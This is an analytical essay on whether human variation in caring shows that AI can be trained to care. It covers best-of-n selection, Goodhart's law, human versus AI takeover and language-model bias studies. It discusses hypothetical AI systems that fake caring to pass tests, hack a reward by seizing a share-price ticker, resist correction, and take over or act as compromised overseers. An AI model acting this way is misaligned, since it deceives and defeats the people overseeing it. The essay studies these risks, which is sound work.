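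The diplomats had immunity for years, so they come closest to a test of lasting immunity. Fisman and Miguel found that the longer diplomats stayed in New York, the more unpaid tickets they collected. The proportional increase was greatest among those from the least corrupt countries, who started from a very low level, and it happened almost entirely before enforcement began. Perhaps these diplomats' standards weakened among colleagues who parked wherever they liked. Or perhaps they were cautious at first and gradually learned that the immunity was real, in which case their standards had always been weaker than they looked.

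The evidence for a difference between countries is not strong. When Fisman and Miguel compared each diplomat only with his or her own earlier record, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Even these diplomats had immunity only during their postings, and most could expect to live again in a country where the police could fine them.

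## Does variation between people make trained caring look easier or harder?

Nobody has ever held the kind of power that people fear an AI might get, so we can't observe how a person would behave with it. In 2022, a commenter on Turner and Pope's essay, which had urged alignment researchers to study how people come to care, argued that people treat one another fairly well partly because they have similar amounts of power, and that they treat animals, which have far less power, much worse. The commenter guessed that someone who had held all the power in the world since birth, and had learned to end any conflict by destroying the other side, would probably not care much about anyone.

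Pope agreed that people vary wildly in how much they care about one another and about weaker creatures, but he called this a reason for optimism. He estimated that the most caring person in 1,000 is only ten bits of selection away from the median person.

### Analogy and mechanism

Pope also objected that the critic treated people as a black box instead of explaining step by step how caring forms. Another defender of the essay said the critic's argument was an analogy that left out the mechanism.

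Someone then asked whether anybody had ever explained anything in human psychology to that standard. The defender could give only a partial explanation. A full one would name the reward circuits involved, the childhood experiences that activate them and the stage of learning at which this happens, with evidence for each. "Humans are nice because they were selected to be nice" doesn't count, because it doesn't describe what happens in a brain.

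So neither side had a mechanism, which limits Pope's argument as well as the critic's. Pope's inference from "people differ in how much they care" to "developers could make an AI care more than any person does" also relies on outward behaviour.

The critic did suggest part of a mechanism. Healthy, strong people have a selfish reason to support rules that protect the weak, because they may fall ill one day and need the protection themselves. Once the rules exist, they also help people who were never strong. An AI that couldn't fall ill or grow old would lack this reason. The suggestion explains hospitals better than animal sanctuaries, because people don't expect to need a sanctuary themselves. But the critic thought such rules could extend to new cases in ways that are hard to predict.

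One of the essay's defenders agreed that a person raised with total power would probably turn out badly. The remaining disagreement was about whether unusual people show developers how to do better than the typical human.

### Ten bits from the median

One bit of selection halves a group. If you halve 1,000 people ten times, keeping the more caring half each time, about one person is left, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

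Pope added that if whatever produces caring couldn't be strengthened further, people would differ very little in how much they care. Large differences do show that the median person is below the limit, but not how far the limit lies above the kindest person alive. Animal breeders who select for a trait often make quick progress for some generations and then reach a plateau. An AI developer could change things that a breeder can't, but would need to know which things to change.

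People also vary towards caring less, not only towards caring more. Ten bits of selection for less caring would pick out the least caring person in 1,000, who would be well inside the psychopathic range by most estimates of how common psychopathy is. If modest differences in genes and upbringing can produce both extremes, a developer who copied the process slightly wrong might lose as much caring as one who improved it would gain.

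A larger difficulty is that Pope starts counting from the median person, who already has a human brain and human rewards. Nobody knows how many bits separate that person from an untrained neural network. Steven Byrnes expects a description of the human reward system to need more than 1,000 lines of code. At 40 characters per line and one bit per character, 1,000 lines come to 40,000 bits. Pope recommends understanding the mechanism, and developers who did wouldn't have to find those lines by trial and error, but the ten-bit figure doesn't show how hard the mechanism would be to understand.

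Ten bits slightly overstates how much picking the best of 1,000 changes the result. It takes ten bits to say which of 1,000 particular people won, but with a different 1,000, someone else would have won, so the winner's level of caring is less exactly fixed than that. The usual formula for how far picking the best of *n* shifts the distribution of outcomes is log(*n*) − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which for 1,000 candidates gives about 8.5 bits. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that this formula can give far too high a figure. Selection can only use the variation that exists, so if candidates came in only two equally common grades, picking the best could never shift the distribution by more than one bit, however many candidates there were.

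### What the winner is best at

Ten bits can be converted into an amount of kindness if we assume that people's scores on a test of kindness follow a bell curve. A formula from Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, puts the top scorer of 1,000 about 3.24 standard deviations above the average. That is a very unusual person, but unusual on the test, which is not the same as caring. If caring and test scores rise together in a straight line, the expected gain is

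gain in caring = correlation between test and caring × winner's lead on the test

Nobody knows how strongly any real test correlates with caring. If the correlation were 0.3, a figure chosen only for illustration, the winner would on average be 0.3 × 3.24 ≈ 1 standard deviation more caring than the average person. That would still be useful, because someone at that level cares more than about 83 people in 100. But it is well below the level of the most caring person in 1,000, and about one time in six the winner would be less caring than average.

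The rest of the winner's lead comes from everything else that raises the score. With a correlation of 0.3, caring accounts for only 9 per cent of the variation in scores. The winner is about 3.1 standard deviations above average on the other influences combined, which might include prudence, charm, a wish for approval or skill at guessing what the tester wants. A developer who selected this way would have found a candidate who was somewhat caring and extremely good at appearing to care.

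Testing more candidates helps less than one might expect:

| Candidates | Bits | Winner's lead on the test | Gain in caring, correlation 0.3 | Gain in caring, correlation 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 1.54 | 0.46 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 2.51 | 0.75 | 1.76 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 3.24 | 0.97 | 2.27 |
| 1 million | 19.9 | 4.87 | 1.46 | 3.41 |
| 10 billion | 33.2 | 6.45 | 1.93 | 4.51 |

The last three columns are in standard deviations. Using the better test to choose among 10 candidates yields a slightly larger gain than using the worse one to choose among 1,000. Using the worse test on ten billion people, more than are now alive, would still yield a smaller gain than using the better test on 1,000.

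*Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a web page that collects ways of computing such figures, also warns against the opposite mistake of dismissing a measure because the person who comes top on one trait seldom comes top on a related one. With a correlation of 0.25 and a group of 20, the same person comes top on both about 11% of the time, compared with 5% if the traits were unrelated. But the person who comes top on the first trait will still tend to be above average on the second, so one exceptionally caring person with the wrong test score doesn't prove the test worthless.

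### Kindness among equals

The correlation may well be low for the kind of caring that matters here. Almost everything we know about anyone's kindness comes from watching them among people who could reward them, retaliate or gossip. In those conditions, a caring person and a prudent one mostly do the same things. Total power would remove the reasons for prudence but leave the caring, so two people with the same record might behave quite differently. In the Swiss leadership experiments, honesty gave little protection against the corrupting effect of extra power, which also suggests that the correlation would be low.

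Another commenter under the 2022 essay imagined an AI chief executive whose reward is the company's share price. While the AI is weak, it can raise the price only by making the company more valuable. Once it is strong enough, it can take over the ticker that displays the price and show any number it likes, with no change in its aim. Earlier tests, however long, would have shown an excellent manager, because a weak AI behaves the same way whether it aims for a high number on the ticker or a valuable company.

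Better tests use situations in which caring and prudence would lead to different actions. The lost wallets with a key inside are a small example. An AI developer has an advantage over a psychologist because it could put the same system through thousands of staged temptations, each with no memory of the earlier ones, though the staging would have to be convincing.

### When choosing harder backfires

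The table assumes that the test's errors follow a bell curve and are the same size for all candidates. Mathematicians have studied what happens when they don't, usually under the name of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, treat the measure as the true goal plus an error. With bell-curve errors, choosing higher scorers keeps helping, though the score becomes less and less useful for distinguishing between the best candidates. If huge errors are much more common than a bell curve allows, the top scores come mostly from error, and beyond some point a higher score can mean a worse result. For errors like these, they estimate that picking safely from the top 1 per cent would require a correlation of about 0.99995 between the measure and the goal.

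In AI training, the score often comes from a reward model, a program that stands in for a human judge. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that when the reward model's errors are sometimes enormous, a system can earn a very high score and be no more useful than it was before training. They examined two reward models and found that the scores mostly looked free of such extremes, which is mildly reassuring. But their guarantee that training will work also requires the errors to be unrelated to the true value, and they doubted that this holds in practice.

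For caring it very likely doesn't hold, because the people with the most reason to fake kindness are those who have little of it. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analysed a case of this sort, in which a computer repeatedly picked the highest-scoring of up to 512 candidates. The errors in the scores followed a bell curve but were largest for the worst candidates. In four of the six versions, choosing from more candidates eventually made the result worse, and in the worst case the winner was worse than a candidate picked at random. This happened even in a version where the scores ranked most candidates correctly, with 0.828 on a standard measure of ranking where 1 is perfect.

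Suppose that 1 candidate in 100 cares about nobody but has learned to score higher on tests of kindness than any sincere candidate. A developer who picks at random has a 1% chance of choosing an uncaring candidate. Picking the top scorer out of 10 raises that chance to about 10%, and picking the top scorer out of 100 raises it to about 63%. With 1,000 candidates, the top scorer is almost certain to be uncaring. Selecting from more candidates therefore makes a bad choice more likely, but the developer would see only that the scores were rising.

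How often this happens with real systems is an open question. When Gui and colleagues tested real reward models, failures at the top of the range were rare, and all occurred when the AI was writing code. But those models judged whether answers were correct. Judging whether an AI cares may be harder, because an uncaring AI could have a motive to appear caring.

Pope could fairly reply that he used the bits to measure how much people differ, and never proposed picking the kindest-looking AI out of a thousand. He hoped researchers would find the cause of the difference and strengthen it, which would avoid the problem of actors if they found the right cause. But to find it, they would have to compare very caring people with others, so they would first need a way to tell who is very caring. If they used a poor test, they might find the cause of charm instead of caring.

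### Parents, pets and vegans

Several people answered the critic with examples of caring across a large gap in power, the most familiar being parents. A newborn can't return a favor, and it can't punish or outwit anyone, yet most parents make great sacrifices to look after theirs. This refutes the idea that people care only about their equals.

Parental love is of limited use to an AI developer, however. It is one of the most selective kinds of caring, and a mother who would die for her own baby may feel little for the baby next door. It probably depends on drives that evolved for the purpose, which an AI would not have by default. It also fails often enough that governments employ people to remove children from parents who neglect or beat them.

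Pets show that affection can cross species, but they too are only partly reassuring. Owners feed their animals, pay for their operations and grieve when they die. Owners also decide whether their pets may breed and sometimes when they should die, and many owners eat other animals, such as pigs. If an AI cared about people in this way, people might live in comfort but have no say in anything important.

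Vegans are a better example, because many of them give something up for animals they have never met. One vegan commenter noted that such minds already exist and suggested studying how they came about. The commenter guessed that the instinct to protect children had spread to animals, so that they felt just as important as human children. Even meat-eaters who call themselves "cat moms" seemed to show a weaker form of this. If so, researchers should study how parental instincts work and how they come to cover creatures other than one's own young.

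This is one person's account of their own mind, and another commenter doubted the psychological theory behind it. Still, the example seriously weakens the critic's argument, because it shows that a person can value the welfare of far weaker beings that will never be able to retaliate. But avoiding meat is a modest sacrifice, and vegans make it while living under the same laws and among the same neighbours as everyone else. None of them has had the power to settle every conflict by force, so their example doesn't show that caring about the powerless would last in someone who had nothing to fear.

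People who gained that much power might also gain power over their own feelings. One commenter observed that people already take MDMA to feel more love, and that armies have used drugs to make soldiers more ruthless. An AI could presumably adjust itself more easily. Elsewhere in the discussion, a defender of the essay asked readers to imagine pills that could give them any values they liked. Most people who understood the pills wouldn't choose one that made them enjoy killing, because they would judge it by the values they have now. But someone who was kind mostly out of prudence might take a pill to get rid of their remaining guilt.

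### What birds taught the Wright brothers

Pope's other answer was the comparison between birds and cargo planes. If the comparison holds, the fact that few people care about the powerless need not limit what a developer could build from the same principles.

The comparison simplifies the history. As one commenter noted, historians disagree about how much the Wright brothers learned from birds. Wilbur Wright noticed that birds roll by changing the angle of their wingtips, and the brothers decided that an aeroplane should bank in the same way. They couldn't see how to do it with artificial wings until Wilbur happened to twist a long cardboard box in their bicycle shop. They learned from birds what to aim for but had to invent the means. Pope hopes human caring can play roughly the same role for AI.

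The comparison is weakest on testing. Engineers can measure lift on a small model in a wind tunnel, and they know how it grows with speed and wing size. If they are wrong and the prototype crashes, they can build another. Nobody has a unit for caring, or a rule for how it changes as a mind becomes more powerful. If a test actually gave an AI total power and went badly, the AI could prevent anybody from trying again.

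### A hundred minds or a hundred copies

The vegan commenter also argued that it doesn't matter that most people fail to care about weaker beings, because the task is to make one artificial mind care, not a whole civilisation. This makes the task look easier. But civilisations contain many different minds, and that is part of what keeps the worst people in check.

Suppose that each mind a process produces has a 1 per cent chance of lacking care. If the process makes 100 minds independently, about one of them will lack care, and the other 99 can restrain that one. If a developer makes one mind and copies it 100 times, there is a 99 per cent chance that all the copies care and a 1 per cent chance that none do. The expected number of uncaring minds is one in both cases, but if the copies lack care, there are no caring minds among them to restrain the rest.

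Which arrangement is safer depends on how many uncaring minds it takes to cause a disaster:

| Uncaring minds needed for a disaster | Chance with 100 independent minds | Chance with 100 copies of one mind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 1% |
| 2 | 26% | 1% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 1% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 1% |
| 10 | less than 1 in 10 million | 1% |

Copies of one mind would be much safer than independent minds if a single rogue mind could do irreparable harm. But independent minds would be safer if a disaster required five or more to act together, as has mostly been the case in human history, because even a dictator needs soldiers and clerks who cooperate.

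Byrnes's explanation of why institutions work depends on such people usually being in a minority. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien*, he asks readers to imagine designing a government on the assumption that anyone might be a traitor, including the people who count the votes and those with access to weapons. He thinks no system of checks and balances could cope. In his view, ours work because something like 99 per cent of people willingly follow norms, take pride in it, and go to some trouble to punish those who don't. A country can then have police officers, judges and tax collectors of whom 99 per cent are honest and can find and remove most of the others.

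The 99 per cent is a rough guess. As evidence, Byrnes points out that a good constitution doesn't turn a deeply corrupt country into Switzerland. He also mentions that a former boss he considers a sociopath now runs research at a major American university, so the honest majority doesn't catch everyone.

People can follow norms without caring about others. Byrnes writes that most people will proudly adopt almost any norm. The policemen at Józefów did much of their killing to meet their comrades' expectations. An institution is stable when 99 per cent of people willingly follow its norms, but it can still be terrible.

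Byrnes expects that, by default, no powerful AIs will follow norms willingly, because nobody will have built in the rewards that make people do so. The AIs meant to enforce the rules would then be as ready to break them as the others. But he accepts that if developers could get almost all AIs to follow norms willingly, pessimists would be misleading people by describing a world of universal treachery.

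The example of the copies complicates this, because "almost all" can't be true of a single mind. Suppose that three AI systems vote on whether to shut down a fourth. If each has an independent 1 per cent chance of lacking care, the chance that at least two lack it is about 1 in 3,400. If the three are copies of one another, the chance is 1 in 100, and if the fourth is also a copy, the voters will lack care whenever it does, which is when they most need to act. Real AI systems would probably fall between fully independent systems and copies, because different companies train theirs on similar data with similar methods, so a flaw in one may well turn up in the others.

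Copying also makes Pope's ten bits matter more. A society cannot replace its officials with copies of its kindest citizen, but a developer who found the one mind in 1,000 that cared most could run it everywhere. If the test instead picked a mind that only pretended to care, that mind would also run everywhere, including in the systems meant to catch it. A developer could limit that danger by using overseers trained separately and in different ways, but this would raise the chance that at least one of them lacks care.

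## If humans fail the test of alignment, is the test wrong?

Filling the world with copies of the kindest citizen would be safe only if everyone else could live with what that person did with total power. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks how many people would pass this test. He finds that a common argument for expecting disaster from AI also implies that almost everyone would fail, unless its supporters add to it.

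### The case against AI, applied to people

The argument starts from Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile, meaning that a future missing just one ingredient could be worth almost nothing. Minds that never got bored might replay one perfect experience forever. People who didn't mind losing touch with reality might spend their lives in machines that fed them pleasant illusions. A future without consciousness could be busy and prosperous but have nobody to enjoy it.

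Extremal Goodhart is the closest thing to a formal argument for this that Carlsmith has found. It is the form of Goodhart's law in which two things rise together in every familiar case but stop doing so at extremes. For example, an engineer might survey houses with rooms between 5 and 20 degrees, find that people are more comfortable in warmer rooms, and build a machine to raise the temperature as far as it can. The machine makes people comfortable if it has a small heater, but kills them if it has a furnace that can reach 200 degrees. The survey was accurate and the machine's goal is the same in both cases, but the furnace can heat rooms beyond the range the survey covered.

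Carlsmith's general version concerns an agent powerful enough to search through options nobody has seen. The option that scores highest on a slightly wrong goal may be no better, by the right goal, than one picked at random, and most random arrangements of matter are worthless. Alignment researchers call an agent with such a goal a "paperclipper", after the stock example of an AI that turns the universe into paperclips.

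Applied to people, the argument runs as follows.

1. Under extreme optimisation, a small error in values leads to an almost worthless future.
2. Once advanced AI exists, some agent will optimise the future that hard.
3. The future will therefore be almost worthless unless that agent's values are exactly right.
4. People's values differ, and might still differ after everyone had thought them through.
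5. From any one person's point of view, then, most other people are paperclippers.

The fourth step is easy to believe. Carlsmith has friends who would accept the endless bliss or the pleasant illusions that Yudkowsky considers worthless. He also borrows the blogger Scott Alexander's comparison of moral systems to train lines in the San Francisco area. Several lines share one stretch of track, but beyond it one ends in Richmond and another in Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. Moral systems agree that stealing from the poor is wrong because people built them to fit the same ordinary judgements. But with total power, a classical utilitarian might fill the universe with bliss, while a negative utilitarian, who cares only about reducing suffering, might prefer to empty it.

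If alignment requires exact agreement, people can't trust their future selves either, because a book, a love affair or indigestion can change what they want. One reader of the essay wouldn't trust even their present self with power, because it corrupts and they could work out how to use it safely only by discussing it with equals.

Neither Carlsmith nor Yudkowsky accepts this conclusion, and Carlsmith thinks that a great many people would do much better than paperclips. But he argues that the premises lead to it unless somebody changes them. People who fear AI often lose patience when others ask whose values it should have, because they think it hardly matters who is in charge if the AI is about to kill everyone. Carlsmith agrees that such disputes should sometimes be put aside, but we can still use them to test whether the argument is sound. Small differences in values may do less harm than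 the argument requires, or people might come to agree if they reflected for long enough. Otherwise, the conclusion applies to anyone with unchecked power, human or not.

### How close is close enough?

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, had already used differences between people to question whether AI would be catastrophic. Because people's values differ, human values form a region rather than a single point. If an AI's values fell inside that region, a future shaped by the AI should be no worse, on average, than one shaped by some other person. Even one person might reach different conclusions depending on accidents in how they reflected. In a larger region around this one, incentives can still keep behavior in line, as they do with most cruel people, though Grace expects that region to be smaller for very capable AI. Pessimists therefore have to show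 that training misses by too much, not just that it is imperfect, and nobody knows how large a miss would be catastrophic.

Grace also doubts that value is fragile in the way Yudkowsky describes. In his examples, an AI's values lack a whole ingredient of human values, such as boredom. A child drawing a face from memory may leave out the nose, but AI systems trained on photographs produce faces that almost always have one. Grace suspects that an AI trained on plenty of examples of human values would get some proportions slightly wrong but seldom leave out a whole part.

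A simple calculation shows how much the kind of error matters. Suppose that a future contains only friendship and discovery, and that a person needs some of each:

value = friendship^*w* × discovery^(1 − *w*)

Here friendship and discovery are the shares of resources that go to each, and *w*, between 0 and 1, is the importance of friendship. A ruler with total power would give friendship a share of *w*. The table shows the result for a subject who thinks the two are equally important.

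| Importance of friendship to the ruler | Value to the subject, as a share of the best possible |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% |
| 0.6 | 98% |
| 0.8 | 80% |
| 0.95 | 44% |
| 1 | 0% |

The subject loses almost nothing if the ruler cares somewhat more about friendship, which supports Grace, but loses everything if the ruler gives discovery no weight, which supports Yudkowsky.

However, the calculation assumes that ruler and subject agree about what friendship is. Suppose the ruler also counts a computer program that displays a smiling face as a friend, and that such programs take fewer resources to make than people. The ruler will use friendship's share for programs, and the subject will get no friendship. The disagreement didn't matter while people were the only available friends, just as the engineer's mistake didn't matter while the only heater was small. Carlsmith describes this kind of difference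 when he imagines utilitarians splitting into factions that define perfect pleasure slightly differently.

Grace's comparison with faces doesn't remove this worry. A system that generates typical faces does well, but searching for the image that a recognition program scores highest can produce a pattern that no person would call a face. Similarly, an AI that imitated typical decent behaviour might do well, but one that searched for the highest score on a learned measure of goodness could end up doing things that no person would call good. The risk therefore depends heavily on how hard AI systems will search. For example, a thermostat that took every opportunity to keep a room at 68 degrees would buy research and build a mining empire. Grace expects customers to want products that pursue their goals much less aggressively, partly because a thermostat like that would keep surprising them.

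Katja Grace also allows that an AI could understand its situation and pretend to have the values its trainers want. Its real values could then be almost anything, so the size of ordinary training errors would not matter. *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* (Jenner and Treutlein, 2022) answers her point by point and argues that an AI's values could differ from human ones by more than people usually acknowledge.

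Two years later, Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart used the same human differences to argue for AI risk. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* gives the example of a utilitarian and a Christian who both work to reduce poverty. With far more power, the utilitarian might replace people with machines that produce pleasure efficiently, while the Christian might devote most resources to glorifying God. Each would consider the other's future a terrible loss. An AI that faithfully served either of them could therefore bring about what most people would call a catastrophe. This is consistent with Grace's earlier argument, which was only that an AI with roughly human values would be no worse than a person, a low standard if a randomly chosen person would be a disastrous ruler.

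### Would people agree after enough thought?

Yudkowsky has advised against thinking of other people as paperclippers. In an older essay, he suggested that even a psychopath shares a moral frame of reference with everyone else if, fully informed, he would take a pill that made him care. Carlsmith objects that nobody has defended the empirical claim that most people would converge. That claim is convenient for anyone who trusts humans but not machines.

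It is also hard to reconcile with Nate Soares's warning that an AI's final values will depend on how it resolves its inner conflicts. Yudkowsky adds that the world corrects false beliefs but doesn't correct values in the same way, so reflection could lead to almost any values. People have inner conflicts to resolve too. Unlike an AI, they share similar bodies, genes and largely similar upbringings, but no one has shown that this is enough to lead them to the same values.

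People might not need to agree if they cared about one another. As one reader of Carlsmith's essay pointed out, part of what someone wants may be for other people to get what they want. If Maria wants Tom to live well by his own standards, it matters much less that she would hate his sort of life. A ruler like Maria would allow for tastes she didn't share. But this works only if her concern covers everyone affected and lasts once she has power, and human caring is least dependable in those two respects.

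### Values outside the conditions that formed them

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, argued in 2018 that human values probably fail in the same ways as trained AI systems. An image classifier trained on ordinary photographs may make mistakes in unfamiliar conditions, a problem researchers call distributional shift. People can also often fool it deliberately with changes too small for a person to notice. Evolution and upbringing also trained people's moral sense on a narrow range of situations, so Dai sees no reason to expect it to work everywhere.

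Dai asks whether a player may switch off a computer game in which seemingly sentient creatures have accidentally evolved. The answer might depend on whether the player saves the game first, even with no intention of resuming it, or whether identical creatures are living in another copy. Leaving the game on isn't a safe default, since it might use resources that could do more good elsewhere. Most people have no clear instinct about what to do, because nothing in human experience has prepared them for the question.

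On this view, even an AI that sincerely tried to help could do great harm. It might give people new powers faster than their moral ideas could adapt. While looking for what people liked most, it might discover something as compelling as an addictive drug, or a moral argument that was wrong but nearly impossible to resist. Deliberate manipulation is another danger. Dai expects attackers to have the advantage because an AI can easily check whether it has changed somebody's mind, while building one that can tell manipulation from honest persuasion is much harder.

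One reader answered that instinct protects people from the dangers of reflection, as when a grand theory calls for killing a whole class of people and they feel that this is wrong. Dai came to think that instinct and reasoning should check each other, but that a skilled persuader can defeat both, citing Nazism and cults. Another reader pointed out that explicit reasoning has worked well in conditions very unlike those our ancestors lived in. Dai has called for evidence on how serious the problem is. For now, the case rests mostly on the analogy with machines, which is weakest where people can notice that a situation is strange and slow down.

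Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, discuss a different doubt about human values, based on arguments that natural selection shaped some of them in a way that gives us reason to distrust them. If people favour their own group only because ancestors who did so left more children, for example, it isn't obvious that an AI should learn to do the same.

### People who refuse to reflect

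Some writers hope that humanity will hold a "long reflection", a period in which people settle what they value before doing anything irreversible. David Althaus warns that fanaticism can lock in drastic disagreements about values, leaving no room for compromise. He also worries about malevolence, meaning traits such as psychopathy, sadism and spite. Fanatics treat questioning their creed as forbidden, so they may never begin to reflect. Some malevolent people would gladly lose their urges, but others regard empathy as a weakness and would refuse Yudkowsky's pill.

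Fanatics and sadists also differ from selfish people in wanting harm for its own sake. Most people who eat meat don't want animals to suffer, so a cheap substitute could let them satisfy both their appetite and their conscience. Someone who believes that sinners deserve torment wants the torment itself, and greater wealth would only help them inflict more of it. In a pilot survey, Althaus found that 22 per cent of religious participants at least tentatively agreed that if hell didn't exist, people should create it to punish sinners. Agreeing with a survey statement doesn't show that someone would act on it, but the result fits the evidence that people can regard cruelty as a duty.

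*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* names fanaticism as a major driver of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800, including the Taiping Rebellion and the Second World War. A reader objected that confident mainstream worldviews can be just as dangerous, citing the "Jakarta Method" killings of 1965–66, in which between 500,000 and a million people were killed with encouragement and intelligence from Western governments. The objection makes convergence look even less likely, because the people responsible for such harm may think of themselves as moderate and rational.

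Fanatics might eventually change their views, since people do leave cults and abandon ideologies. But they usually do so after meeting outsiders or seeing a prediction fail, and a fanatic with total power could avoid both. Human convergence therefore requires people who have time to think, are willing to do so, and can't silence their critics.

### What power has to do with it

Carlsmith points out that the test is demanding: an agent passes only if the world would be good after that agent became all-powerful and rearranged everything to suit its values. People have always lived together without having to pass this test, partly through shared norms and partly because courts, elections, rivals and physical limits have kept anyone from having that much power.

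So the test is a poor measure of whether somebody is a decent neighbour, but that doesn't mean we can drop it for AI. Most people can't land an airliner, but that is no reason to lower the standard for pilots. If an AI were going to have unchecked power, we would need to know how it would use that power, however badly a human would use it.

Preventing any single AI from having so much power would help, but Carlsmith doubts that it would be enough. A world shared by many AIs with different goals might still have no place for people if none of the AIs cared about them. If the AIs were vastly stronger, people would have nothing to offer them in trade and no way to defend themselves. At least some of the power has to belong to agents who care what happens to people.

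A commenter on the essay thought this argument might also imply that population growth is bad for everybody already alive, since it adds powerful strangers with different values. Yet few people, the commenter said, would prefer a world of 800 million to one of 8 billion. The commenter saw no reason to view adding AIs of roughly human ability differently, provided they weren't warlike and were part of human culture. Another reader answered that new people are mostly welcome because most of them care about others and keep to norms when nobody is looking, and that population growth would be terrible if all the newcomers were sociopaths.

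The first commenter replied that selfish people also trade and obey the law, because they gain by it. This fairly describes much of economic life, but it assumes that the law can punish them and that they need other people. A very powerful AI might not need people, and the law might be unable to punish it.

### Would a human ruler be worse?

Comparing AI with people matters more in practice if one or the other is likely to seize power. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a rough research note by Tom Davidson, compares an AI that takes over the world with a person who uses AI to do it. Davidson leans towards thinking the person would be worse.

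Davidson begins with average cases. He considers the AI models of early 2025 more patient, honest and selfless than most people, and he attributes this to their training. Evolution rewarded people for being selfish whenever they could get away with it, and ordinary life still often does. Developers can choose an AI's training data, repeatedly reward it for being kind, and monitor its behaviour and even its reasoning far more closely than any parent can monitor a child. Davidson grants that the reward is for *appearing* nice and helpful, and that as AIs become superhuman, developers may increasingly reward them for trickery.

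The main reply to Davidson, which he raises himself, is that an AI that takes over is one whose training failed, not an average AI. Suppose, for illustration, that every agent had a moral score, that the scores followed a bell curve, and that only agents scoring below −2 would seize power.

| | Average score | Standard deviation | Share that would seize power | Average score of those that would |
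|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0 | 1 | 2.3% | −2.4 |
| AI systems | 1 | 2 | 6.7% | −2.9 |

In this example, AIs are better than people on average, but the AIs that seize power are worse than the people who do, because the AIs' scores are more spread out. The wider spread represents how little anyone knows about what future AIs will value.

However, Davidson thinks a moral threshold is the wrong model. He thinks whether an agent takes over depends mostly on its respect for law and its willingness to cooperate, and for an AI also on whether it lets people correct it. Developers could make an AI value human welfare but fail to make it accept correction. Such an AI might take over because it thought it could help.

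How much comfort this offers depends on how much more likely an AI with bad values would be to take over than one with good values. Suppose developers were 80 per cent sure that training had given an AI good values. If bad values made a takeover twice as likely, the developers should still be 67 per cent sure after a takeover that the AI's values were good. If bad values made it ten times as likely, they should be only 29 per cent sure. Nobody knows the true ratio, but most people don't want an AI to rule them, which would give an AI with good values a reason to hold back that one with bad values would lack.

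Davidson applies the same reasoning to people. Someone who seizes control of the world is probably unusually narcissistic, ruthlessly scheming and psychopathic, traits psychologists call the dark triad. A human ruler might also be sadistic or want revenge, whereas an AI with strange goals would have no reason to torture anybody. But many cruel people are cruel because it gets them something, so a ruler who already had everything might behave better.

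Davidson's note also gives reasons to doubt his optimism. He expected developers to train future AIs increasingly on tasks that a computer grades automatically, such as writing software. These tasks reward making steady progress and avoiding anything unnecessary, neither of which involves caring about people. He suggests training such AIs in simulated companies, with colleagues and customers, and sometimes grading how the AIs treat them.

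Other replies concern how bad the worst outcomes would be. Hardly any human wants humanity to die out, and even a tyrant usually wants admirers. Tyrants also die, and their successors may be kinder, whereas extinction is permanent. Those who share Davidson's view answer that past tyrants needed other people's cooperation. A ruler with advanced AI might not need it, might prefer artificial companions, and might never die.

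One reader accepted most of Davidson's arguments but still concluded that human rule would probably be better, which seems a reasonable reading. The reasoning about failed training is hard to refute, while the hope that an AI would fail only by refusing correction is speculative. Davidson makes a stronger case that keeping a human in charge guarantees very little. Even if training worked as intended and produced an obedient AI, the human in charge could use it to rule as a tyrant.

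### Conclusions that need separate evidence

People draw at least three conclusions from humans failing this test: that AI may be no worse than people, that no agent should hold unchecked power, and that caring can be trained. They often treat these as a single conclusion.

The claim that AI may be no worse than people is a comparison, so evidence of human cruelty makes it easier to believe. It would be true if AIs became very good, but also if people and AIs were equally dangerous with total power. Someone who defends AI by pointing to Stalin lowers the standard but offers no evidence in the AI's favour.

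Each human failing strengthens the case for denying everyone unchecked power, and that case doesn't depend on whether AIs can care. Even if developers trained an AI that cared more than any person has, nobody could confirm beforehand that its caring would survive total power. Limits would still be sensible, at least until people had a much better way to check.

Neither of the other conclusions tells us whether caring can be trained, because that depends on what a learning process does to a mind. An AI that only followed rules could behave no worse than people do and still care about nobody.

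## Do language models trained on human text show the same failings?

Researchers can run versions of many of the same experiments on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, so they don't have to rely on analogies with people. A language model begins as a network that learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. Both kind and cruel people wrote that text, so a good predictor has to be able to continue a racist rant as well as a letter of condolence. Developers call this network a base model. They then train it on examples of requests with good answers (instruction tuning), and often on people's judgements about which of two answers is better (preference tuning). This later training steers the model towards helpful conduct, but the model has already learned to write like almost anyone.

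A model could therefore reproduce human failings without sharing their causes. It has no hypothalamus and no evolutionary history of conflict between groups. The experiments measure what models write and choose, so they can show that a failing appears in a model's behavior but seldom why.

### Sentences about "us" and "them"

*Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2024) tested 77 models by having each write 2,000 sentences that began "We are" or "They are". A separate program classified the sentences as positive, neutral or negative. Of the 56 models that could write from those two words alone, all but four were more positive about "we", and all but six were more negative about "they". The odds that a sentence was positive were 93 per cent higher if it began "We are", and the odds that it was negative were 115 per cent higher if it began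 "They are". In text people wrote on the web, the figures were 68 and 70 per cent, so the models were at least as biased as the writing they had learned from.

Further training reduced these biases in some cases and increased them in others. Instruction-tuned models were less hostile to "them" than the matching base models, though no less favourable to "us", and preference-tuned models tended to show less of both biases. But when Hu and colleagues trained some older models on tweets by American Republicans and Democrats, the two figures rose from 86 and 83 per cent to 361 and 550 per cent. They then removed every positive sentence about "us" and every negative sentence about "them" from the tweets and trained GPT-2, a small early model, on the rest. The resulting model was about as biased as GPT-2 had been before training on any tweets, or less biased.

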